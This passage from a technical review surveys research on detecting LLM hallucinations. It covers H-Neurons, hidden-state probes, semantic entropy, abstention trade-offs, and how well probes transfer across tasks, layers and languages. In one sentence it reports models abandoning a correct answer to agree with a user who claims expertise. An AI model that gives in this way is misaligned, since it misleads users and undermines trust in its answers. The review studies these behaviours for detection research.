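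The test with false texts is also poorly suited to the aim of reducing hallucination. Its compliance rate is the benchmark's accuracy score, which rises when a model answers from the text. If a model ignored a document that said the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars and answered "Paris", it would count as less compliant, but Bang and colleagues would call its answer a hallucination. Suppressing H-Neurons could therefore make a model less faithful to documents.

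The over-compliance account has a further problem. Gao and colleagues selected the neurons by comparing wrong answers with right ones, but a model complies just as much when it answers correctly. Neurons that distinguish the two groups are therefore more likely to be related to missing knowledge or doubt than to compliance. The scaling results suggest that the neurons also affect compliance, but Gao and colleagues don't describe scaling random neurons for comparison, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

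Gao and colleagues also argue that H-Neurons arise in pretraining. When they applied the classifiers from the post-trained models to the corresponding base models, the AUROC was above 0.5 for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most models, post-training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than a typical neuron's. This is good evidence that the signal for wrong answers exists before post-training, but weaker evidence that over-compliance does, because they ran the four compliance tests only on the post-trained models.

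### Replications and the missing test

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions. The choice of neurons was much less stable. The method picked 22 neurons in Gemma across the three datasets, but none appeared in all three selections, and 19 correlated strongly with at least one neuron it had left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled training data, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by an average of only 45% to 69%.

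This is expected if many neurons carry similar information. The penalty makes the probe pick one neuron from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, so the selected neurons are not a unique set of hallucination neurons, even if they predict hallucination well.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the kind of task used for training but only 0.56 on the others. However, the study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, and its tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgments and finding vulnerabilities in code. A model that labels a neutral sentence as positive has made an error, but it hasn't made up a fact. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a universal error signal than against a shared signal for factual questions.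 Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between sets of factual questions in some directions. Their TriviaQA classifier reached 0.87 on BioASQ, but their BioASQ classifier reached only 0.63 on TriviaQA.

Neither the original study nor these two replications report whether suppressing H-Neurons lowers false answers while the number of helpful ones stays the same. Gao and colleagues themselves write that simple suppression is insufficient because a model also has to remain helpful. Cavus and colleagues come closest to a test, and their results are discouraging:

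| Model and questions | Accuracy, no edit | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Both models gave fewer right answers with the neurons switched off. Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but their significance test compares switching them off with leaving the model unedited, not with switching off random neurons. On TriviaQA, switching off random neurons produced a drop more than half as large. Their scoring also counts abstentions as wrong, so the number of false answers may have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

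### Retrieve the fact or restrain the model

If a model has stored a fact, the ideal remedy is to get it to produce that fact. Simhi and colleagues studied errors on questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six when the prompt included three solved examples. Using that prompt again should correct nearly all of these errors, whereas steering corrected less than a quarter. Developers can't know in advance which prompt will work for every fact, but they could ask a question in several ways and compare the answers, and more elaborate methods should have to outperform that approach. Even recovering every stored fact would remove only about a tenth of the wrong answers on TriviaQA, unless hidden knowledge turns out to be common.

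Making a model less compliant can at best replace wrong answers with abstentions. Scaling down the same neurons by the same factor on every question may replace right answers with abstentions at least as often as wrong ones.

Using the neurons to choose when to abstain looks more promising. Suppose a detector had the 81% accuracy found in Mistral-Small, equally for right and wrong answers. If Model A from the 1,000-question example abstained whenever the detector flagged an answer, it would avoid 324 of its 400 wrong answers and lose 114 of its 600 right ones.

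## Probes that flag hallucinated answers and entities

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows why the model made the mistake. For example, a classifier that reads the H-Neurons picks out many wrong answers, although it is unclear what those neurons do. An ordinary probe reads the whole hidden state and doesn't depend on any theory of familiarity, refusal or compliance.

Probes are now fairly good at finding invented names, dates and citations in long answers, where they clearly beat methods that measure a model's uncertainty, but their lead is smaller on short answers. The evidence that probes reduce hallucination is much weaker than the evidence that they detect it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models abstain when a probe flagged an answer, and each of the five models lost roughly half or more of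 its correct answers.

### Building a probe

Researchers first need a few thousand labelled answers from the model. They can check short answers against a reference, but a person or another model has to fact-check longer ones.

To build a probe, researchers save the model's hidden states at chosen tokens and layers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes reading them either just before the answer begins or near its end. Reading them early makes it possible to stop a bad answer before the user sees it, but at that point the model might still give any of several answers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore trains its probe to predict how often the model will get the question wrong. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead averages the hidden states over the whole response. It leaves out the question and any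 source text because true and false responses to the same passage share those tokens.

The next step is to fit a logistic classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the item is hallucinated. With $y = 1$ for hallucinated items and $y = 0$ for correct ones, fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the total of

$$-\bigl[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

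over the training items. A correct answer that the probe scores at 0.6 adds 0.9 to the total, and one that it scores at 0.99 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. If one label is much more common, a probe can look accurate by always predicting it. To avoid this, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) discards examples of the commoner label until the two are equal in number.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers. A model writes that a bridge opened in 1937, and the hidden state at the last digit is (2, −1, 0.5). If the probe's fitted weights are (0.8, −0.6, 1.0) and its offset is −1.2, the sum is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The probe flags the date if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. A real probe for Llama-3.1-8B does the same calculation with 4,096 numbers.

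Researchers should choose the probe's threshold using labelled examples not used in training. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of hallucinated items that the probe flags, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged items that are hallucinated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so it doesn't measure the effect of this choice.

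### From true-false sentences to the model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early and influential probe for detecting false statements. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. To make a false version of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", for example, they took the number from another row. They recorded hidden states as two open models processed the sentences, trained a classifier on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. It classified 71% of sentences correctly on average with OPT-6.7b and 83% with the newer Llama 2 7B, where guessing would score about 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether each sentence was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54% accuracy.

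The classifier, SAPLMA, was a small non-linear neural network with three hidden layers. It worked less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Its AUROC was 0.76 at the best layer, but its accuracy was only 64% because it classified too many sentences as true. Tuning the threshold on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suggested marking false sentences for the user, or deleting and rewriting them, but they tested only detection.

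Later researchers mostly changed the training data. Template sentences about hydrogen are unlike what a chatbot writes, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reported that the classifier also failed on negated sentences. Newer probes usually learn from a model's own answers, and many are linear. The original network still performs well when trained on suitable data, and in a 2026 comparison of 16 detectors it was the best overall on two of four models.

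### Semantic entropy, the main rival

Semantic entropy requires no training labels. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023 on the idea that a model making something up will often make up something different next time. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

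where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a model names the capital of Saskatchewan ten times. If seven answers mean Regina and three mean Saskatoon, the entropy is 0.61. It is zero if all ten agree, and 2.3 if all ten differ. Grouping by meaning matters because "Regina" and "It's the city of Regina" shouldn't count as disagreement.

The method misses errors that the model repeats, such as many of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied.

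Semantic entropy is also slow. With ten samples, the model writes ten more answers, and another model compares up to 45 pairs of them. For a long response with 50 names and dates, checking each one this way takes 500 extra continuations and up to 2,250 comparisons. A linear probe needs one multiplication for each number in a hidden state that the model computes anyway. In *Grounding Probes*, this takes less than half a millisecond, but that design gets the hidden states by running a second model, which takes much longer.

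Probes take little compute to run, but someone has to label the data used to train them. They also need access to hidden states, which the developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

Researchers have tried to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict it from the hidden states of a single answer, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate it more efficiently. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by combining the average and the peak of the model's uncertainty over the tokens of one answer. On eight sets of questions and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample many answers. It needs token probabilities but not hidden states, so probes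 no longer have much of a speed advantage over the best methods of this kind.

### Finding invented entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues look for false entities in long answers, including names, places, dates, quantities and citations. A long answer can contain dozens of true and false details, so one score for the whole text is of little use. The usual alternative is to split the text into claims and check each one, but a checker can't extract claims until a sentence ends, and it then rewrites them in words that no longer match the original tokens. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can flag it as the model writes it.

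They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for detailed factual answers, and added LongFact++, a set about ten times larger that covers specialised topics, biographies, scientific references and landmark court cases. Many prompts asked for as many specific details as possible to bring out hallucinations, so the rate of false entities in this data is probably higher than in ordinary use.

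Claude 4 Sonnet, equipped with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers discarded labels for any entity that didn't appear word for word in the answer, because Claude sometimes annotated entities that weren't there. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, Claude found 81% of 904 errors that the researchers had planted in text based on Wikipedia, but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

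The researchers counted items labelled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. A true but obscure date could therefore get the same label as an invented one, and a probe could learn to flag obscure details. Since Claude also labelled the test data, flagging them would raise the probe's test score.

A linear probe scores every token near the end of the stack, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits errors such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Training follows the same idea, using the loss

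$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \ell\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss given earlier, $i$ runs over tokens and $s$ over entities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs only one high score in each false entity.

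A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable changes to the model's weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters make the hidden states more informative but can also alter what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, unrestrained adapters raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89, but a judge model preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. The altered model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes in next-token probabilities avoided these declines and kept the AUROC at 0.89.

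The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated token was under the model's predicted distribution, and token entropy measures how spread out that distribution was.

| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
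| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The HealthBench and MATH results are more impressive because the probes were not trained on answers from either dataset. The probes' large advantage is specific to long answers. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH.

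Some of that advantage may come from the way Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy. They cut the text just before an entity, sampled ten short continuations, and grouped them. After "She was born in", a model could continue with a city, a country or a year, so the entropy may be high even if every continuation is correct. The probes were also trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, whereas semantic entropy used none.

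Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked fairly well on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. On long answers, the AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the model for this task helped only slightly.

Probes trained on long answers transfer to short ones better than probes trained on short answers transfer to long ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained only on TriviaQA trailed by about 0.10 on LongFact, and more training questions didn't close the gap. A trivia answer has one entity to judge, but in a long answer the probe must also avoid flagging many correct names and dates, which it probably has to learn from examples. Long answers cost much more to label than trivia answers, but the labels can be reused for another model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B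 performed about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

Looking for entities also misses some errors, such as a sentence that falsely connects a real senator to a real treaty. Claude sometimes handled these cases by labelling a whole clause, but the method isn't designed to detect false relationships, faulty reasoning or answers that contradict a supplied document.

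### Newer detectors and what they beat

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network trained on LongFact. They report an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact and 0.92 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.90 and 0.83 for a linear probe. The network also beat perplexity and token entropy, but they didn't test semantic entropy.

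These figures are doubtful. Each probe's AUROC is identical to its accuracy in every row of the results table, so one column is probably a copy of the other. Perplexity also has an AUROC of 0.30 on TriviaQA, far worse than guessing. Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, reported in a separate column, improved only from 69% to 70% on LongFact.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs were always within 0.01 of each other. A more complicated classifier therefore seems to add little when it uses the same hidden state. Some newer designs use more hidden states. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compresses hidden states from all layers and tokens, and *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) labels each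 token using networks that take its neighbours into account.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 16 detectors on the same answers, which four models gave to 17 sets of tasks, including trivia, summaries, mathematics and code. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Model | Best detector using internal states | Best other detector | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
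| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (SAPLMA) | 0.73 (perplexity) | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 (MIND) | 0.69 (agreement between samples) | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 (SAPLMA) | 0.72 (self-evaluation) | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 (MIND) | 0.71 (self-evaluation) | 0.58 |

MIND is another classifier that takes hidden states as input. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "False" to flag hallucinations.

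The best internal detector leads by 0.04 to 0.06, which is useful but much smaller than the 0.16 gap between the linear probe and semantic entropy on LongFact. Semantic entropy also scored below perplexity on all four models, so it is a weak baseline in this setting. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used five samples, while Obeso and colleagues used ten.

Methods that read hidden states do not always detect hallucinations well. One of them, CCS, averaged only 0.57 on both Llama models. On summaries, no detector of any kind scored above 0.70.

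In a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, the best internal detector beat every other kind on all seven question sets, but by less than 0.02 on three of them. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.87 and self-evaluation 0.86. The best internal detector also varied between sets, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

### Acting on a flag

These AUROCs all measure detection, but Obeso and colleagues also tested acting on the flags. They asked five models questions from SimpleQA and monitored their answers with adapter probes. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and abstained. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

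The table gives their results as answers per 1,000 questions. The last column shows how many wrong answers would remain if each model abstained just as often but at random.

| Model | Right, no probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe | Wrong, random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 | 138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 | 18 |
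| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 | 106 |

The probe removed 454 of Llama-3.3-70B's 549 wrong answers, but abstaining at random equally often would have removed 411. The probe removed 43 more wrong answers than chance would have, and kept 43 more right ones. In Qwen, it removed hardly more wrong answers than chance. These models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so almost any rule that makes them abstain often will remove many wrong answers.

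If Llama-3.3-70B's abstentions are treated as flags for wrong answers, their AUROC is 0.64, far below the 0.98 on TriviaQA. The full range of probe scores might separate right from wrong answers better than this one threshold does. The TriviaQA test was also easier, because it included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. Obeso and colleagues compared the probe only with normal answering, so it is unclear whether abstaining when token probability was low would have worked about as well. They consider the loss of about half the right answers too large for practical use.

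They also give a few examples in which lightly restrained adapters made the model itself more cautious. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it couldn't confirm the name. These anecdotes don't provide a hallucination rate.

Withholding a long answer because of one wrong date would discard the rest of the answer too. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them false. With the threshold set to flag 10% of true entities, the adapter probe on Llama-3.3-70B would flag about 145 false entities and 80 true ones. Deleting all the flagged entities would reduce the false share from 20% to 7%, but would also remove a tenth of the true entities. Highlighting them would leave all 200 false entities in the text, about 145 of them with a warning. Looking them up would take about 225 searches instead of 1,000 and could correct some of the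 errors, but the 55 or so false entities that the probe missed would remain. Obeso and colleagues didn't test deletion, highlighting or lookup on long answers.

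## What a hallucination probe reads, and where it stops working

A probe learns whatever best separates the right and wrong answers in its training data. This could be whether the answer is true, but wrong answers also tend to concern obscure subjects, come from harder questions and leave the model less certain. A probe can get a high AUROC by tracking any of these, and where it fails depends on which one it tracks. A probe that tracks familiarity, for instance, will miss false claims about famous people.

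Most probes seem to measure a mixture of things, often more the model's recall of the subject and its uncertainty than whether its answer is true. There is decent evidence that they also detect something about the particular answer, but this signal is weak for errors about familiar subjects and often differs between kinds of task.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a probe will fail under different conditions.

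| What the probe may track | An experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | Add "not" to each sentence, which reverses its truth but keeps its subject |
| The model's uncertainty | Compare right and wrong answers to which the model gives equal probability |
| Familiarity of the entity | Compare right and wrong answers about equally familiar entities |
| Difficulty of the question | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
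| A quirk of the dataset | Try to match the probe using only length or wording |

Length is a minor problem, at least in *Grounding Probes*. Response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.66, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* has a more worrying result. On one dataset, its probes scored at least 0.997, but a simple measure of how widely the model spread its attention in the first layer scored 0.87 to 0.94. The model has done very little processing by that layer, so the true and false examples probably differ in their wording.

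The near-perfect separation of famous from invented athletes that Brzezinka found in four Bielik models also held for cities, writers and musicians. Probes trained on one type of entity averaged 0.92 to 0.99 on the others. The largest drops involved cities, whose questions were worded differently. When the wording was the same, transfer to cities returned to at least 0.999.

Telling right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, but another scored below what probes can reach by chance on shuffled labels. With only 42 famous athletes per model, neither result is very reliable.

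### The signal in the exact answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions from ten datasets with no set length, then used a language model to find the exact answer in each response, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Linear probes worked best on the exact answer's tokens. The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions of two models. The first row uses the lowest score (before conversion to a probability) that the model gave to any token in the exact answer, instead of a probe.

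| Detector | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A probe at the end of the question presumably tracks familiarity, difficulty or an early sign of uncertainty. It can't be checking whether an answer is true, because the model hasn't written one yet. On TriviaQA, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 or 0.77, and probing at the exact answer instead added only 0.09 for Mistral and 0.06 for Llama. On mathematics, where the model may still have to work out the answer as it writes, the gain was 0.20 for Mistral and 0.23 for Llama.

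Another experiment provides better evidence that the probe's rating depends on something about the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. On TriviaQA, this raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including those where the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The question's familiarity and difficulty are the same for all 30 answers, so they can't explain the gain. Picking the most common answer wouldn't have helped on questions where that answer was wrong. Accuracy improved very little on questions that the model usually got right, and Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic test, not a remedy.

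*Inside-Out* uses the same idea to define knowledge. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, which is the AUROC for that question. The score can come from token probabilities, to measure the knowledge a model expresses, or from hidden states, to measure what it may know without expressing it.

The source of the signal may also depend on how well known the entity in the question is. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that for popular entities the signal depends mostly on information passing from the question to the answer, while for obscure ones it comes more from the generated answer itself. A probe trained mainly on popular entities could therefore learn the wrong cues for obscure ones.

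### One truth direction or several

If models represented truth in one consistent way, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which is better than chance, but the probes rarely outperformed using the lowest token score in the answer, a method that needs no training. The main exceptions were when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense.

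This negative result is fairly convincing because the test favored the probes. Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset and counted a probe as successful even if it ranked answers backwards.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found even less overlap. They trained a linear probe for each model, layer and dataset to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct. Their 16 datasets ranged from trivia to computer code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe at the best layer was 58% accurate on one set of mathematical word problems and 76% accurate on TriviaQA. The directions that probes learned from different datasets were almost at right angles, and most probes performed close to chance on datasets they weren't trained on. But probes often transferred from one mathematics dataset to another, and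 from one set of factual questions to another.

Cohen and colleagues call these directions types of uncertainty, but the probes were trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the directions could also reflect familiarity or difficulty. The experiment may also exaggerate how separate the directions are, because it measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank answers from a new dataset well even when its old threshold puts nearly all of them on one side.

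Angles can be misleading as well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions. Two probes may differ a lot along the remaining ones, which changes the angle between them but hardly affects their scores. They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data:

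$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe whose scores closely match a good probe's is bound to do well. But the result means that directions at right angles need not represent separate kinds of uncertainty.

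Ying and colleagues found better transfer than Orgad and colleagues. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. These probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one, including those cases.

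They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of falsehood can miss it. This is plausible, but a probe trained on every kind of falsehood could get much the same result by adding several narrow directions together. Testing that probe on a kind of falsehood left out of its training would be more convincing.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual sentences had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. That would be surprising if every dataset had its own direction, although simple sentences may just be cleaner training data. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier findings on more realistic statements and only partly confirmed them. Generalising to answers the model had written remained difficult.

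The signal is much simpler within a single controlled setting. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used paired examples and found that one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, accounted for nearly all of the signal. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. This suggests that the simplicity of linear probes is not the problem, since a more complicated probe would still have to handle a direction that changes between tasks.

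### False recall that resembles true recall

Confident errors are the hardest test of what a probe has learned, because the model's uncertainty no longer gives them away. There is also a limit that no classifier can overcome. Suppose false and true recall produce the same distribution of hidden states:

$$p(h \mid \text{false recall}) = p(h \mid \text{true recall})$$

Then any score calculated from $h$ has the same distribution in both groups, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

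Cheang and colleagues argue that some errors come close to this limit. They trained detectors separately on errors driven by a strong association with the subject, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, and on errors without one. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
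| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's monthly Wikipedia views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Wikipedia views detected errors not driven by association almost as well as the probes did, even though view counts contain no information about the answer or the model's computation. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from familiarity. On association-driven errors, token probability and Wikipedia views did no better than guessing, and the probes did only a little better.

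This supports the claim that probes mainly track recall, but it doesn't prove that hidden states contain no information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 means the two groups differ somewhat, and each probe had only 2,000 training examples. Part of the similarity also comes from the method, which selects errors in which the model depended on the subject more than it did for the average correct answer.

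The probes that Huang and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B's confident errors did better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Huang and colleagues selected errors by the model's confidence and many of them concerned obscure entities, so a familiarity signal could still have helped the probes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a probe can separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones about equally familiar subjects.

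Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, created facts of their own so that they could be sure what a model had learned. They trained small adapters for Qwen2.5-3B to associate 1,600 invented identifiers with five-digit codes, then asked about identifiers that were either in the training data or new. For each learned fact $i$, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from several versions of the question to get a centre $m_i$. They then measured how far the hidden state for a new question was from the nearest centre:

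$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

Correct answers were close to one of the centres, and hallucinations were far from all of them. A threshold on this distance caught every hallucination without rejecting any correct answer. A threshold on entropy would have had to reject 99.5% of correct answers to catch every hallucination, because about 13% of hallucinations had almost no entropy. Entropy still had an AUROC of 0.968 across the experiment's five conditions, compared with 0.993 for distance, so the large difference in rejected answers is partly a result of requiring every hallucination to be caught.

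Without adapters, distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on 196 ordinary factual questions, while entropy had 0.622. The perfect score is somewhat suspicious, and distance's AUROC fell to 0.858 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

This is good evidence that hidden states can show when a model lacks a fact, even if its output looks confident. But the hallucinations concerned identifiers the model had never seen, so the evidence is more about familiarity than truth. Liang and colleagues also tested identifiers the model had learned, with a conflicting code in the prompt. The nearest centre belonged to the right identifier in 96% of cases, whether or not the answer was right, and the AUROC was below 0.75. The method therefore has the same weakness that Cheang and colleagues found in probes. It also needs a centre for each stored fact, and no one has a list of every fact a commercial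 model has stored.

### Which layers carry the signal

Cohen and colleagues got the most reliable predictions from layers between half and three quarters of the way through the model. In Mistral-7B, accuracy peaked at layer 17 of 32. Orgad and colleagues also found that middle to late layers usually worked best, but Liang and colleagues' main results come from the final layer.

These studies measured different things. Cohen and colleagues predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it, while Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best on the answer tokens. Liang and colleagues measured distance to stored facts, which probably works well at the end because the model is about to turn the hidden state there into an answer. A trained probe might still do as well or better in the middle.

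The best layer also depends on the task and on how demanding the test is. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from layer 4 onward were nearly perfect on similar sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." These probes had probably learned whether the city and country belong together, which matches whether the sentence is true only when it doesn't contain "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list belong to a country, probes could detect truth only in later layers.

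A search for the best layer can also single one out by chance. Lee and colleagues found the signal across a continuous band of layers, and combining those layers worked as well as knowing the best one in advance.

### Changing the task, language, model or reasoning

The table shows how far AUROC fell in some of these tests. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers lost much less AUROC when applied to short ones.

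| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| New type of entity (Brzezinka) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 |
| New kind of task, using selected neurons (Vaddi and Vaddi) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| From ordinary statements to giving in to a user (Ying and colleagues) | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| From plain to negated sentences, early layers (Poulis and colleagues) | close to 1 | close to 0 |

Probes also usually perform worse when tested in a language they weren't trained on. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) asked six models the same 772 questions in English and Arabic, and used a detector based on measures such as how much hidden states changed between layers. When the detector was trained and tested in the same language, the best AUROC was 0.83 in English and 0.79 in Arabic. Training in one language and testing in the other lowered performance for every model, even with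 the measurements rescaled separately for each language. The drop was smaller for multilingual models than for those designed mainly for Arabic.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also reports that detectors trained on English perform significantly worse on other languages. Detectors trained on several languages together performed close to the level of detectors trained on the same language they were tested on. This looks like a fairly practical fix if someone can label answers in each language.

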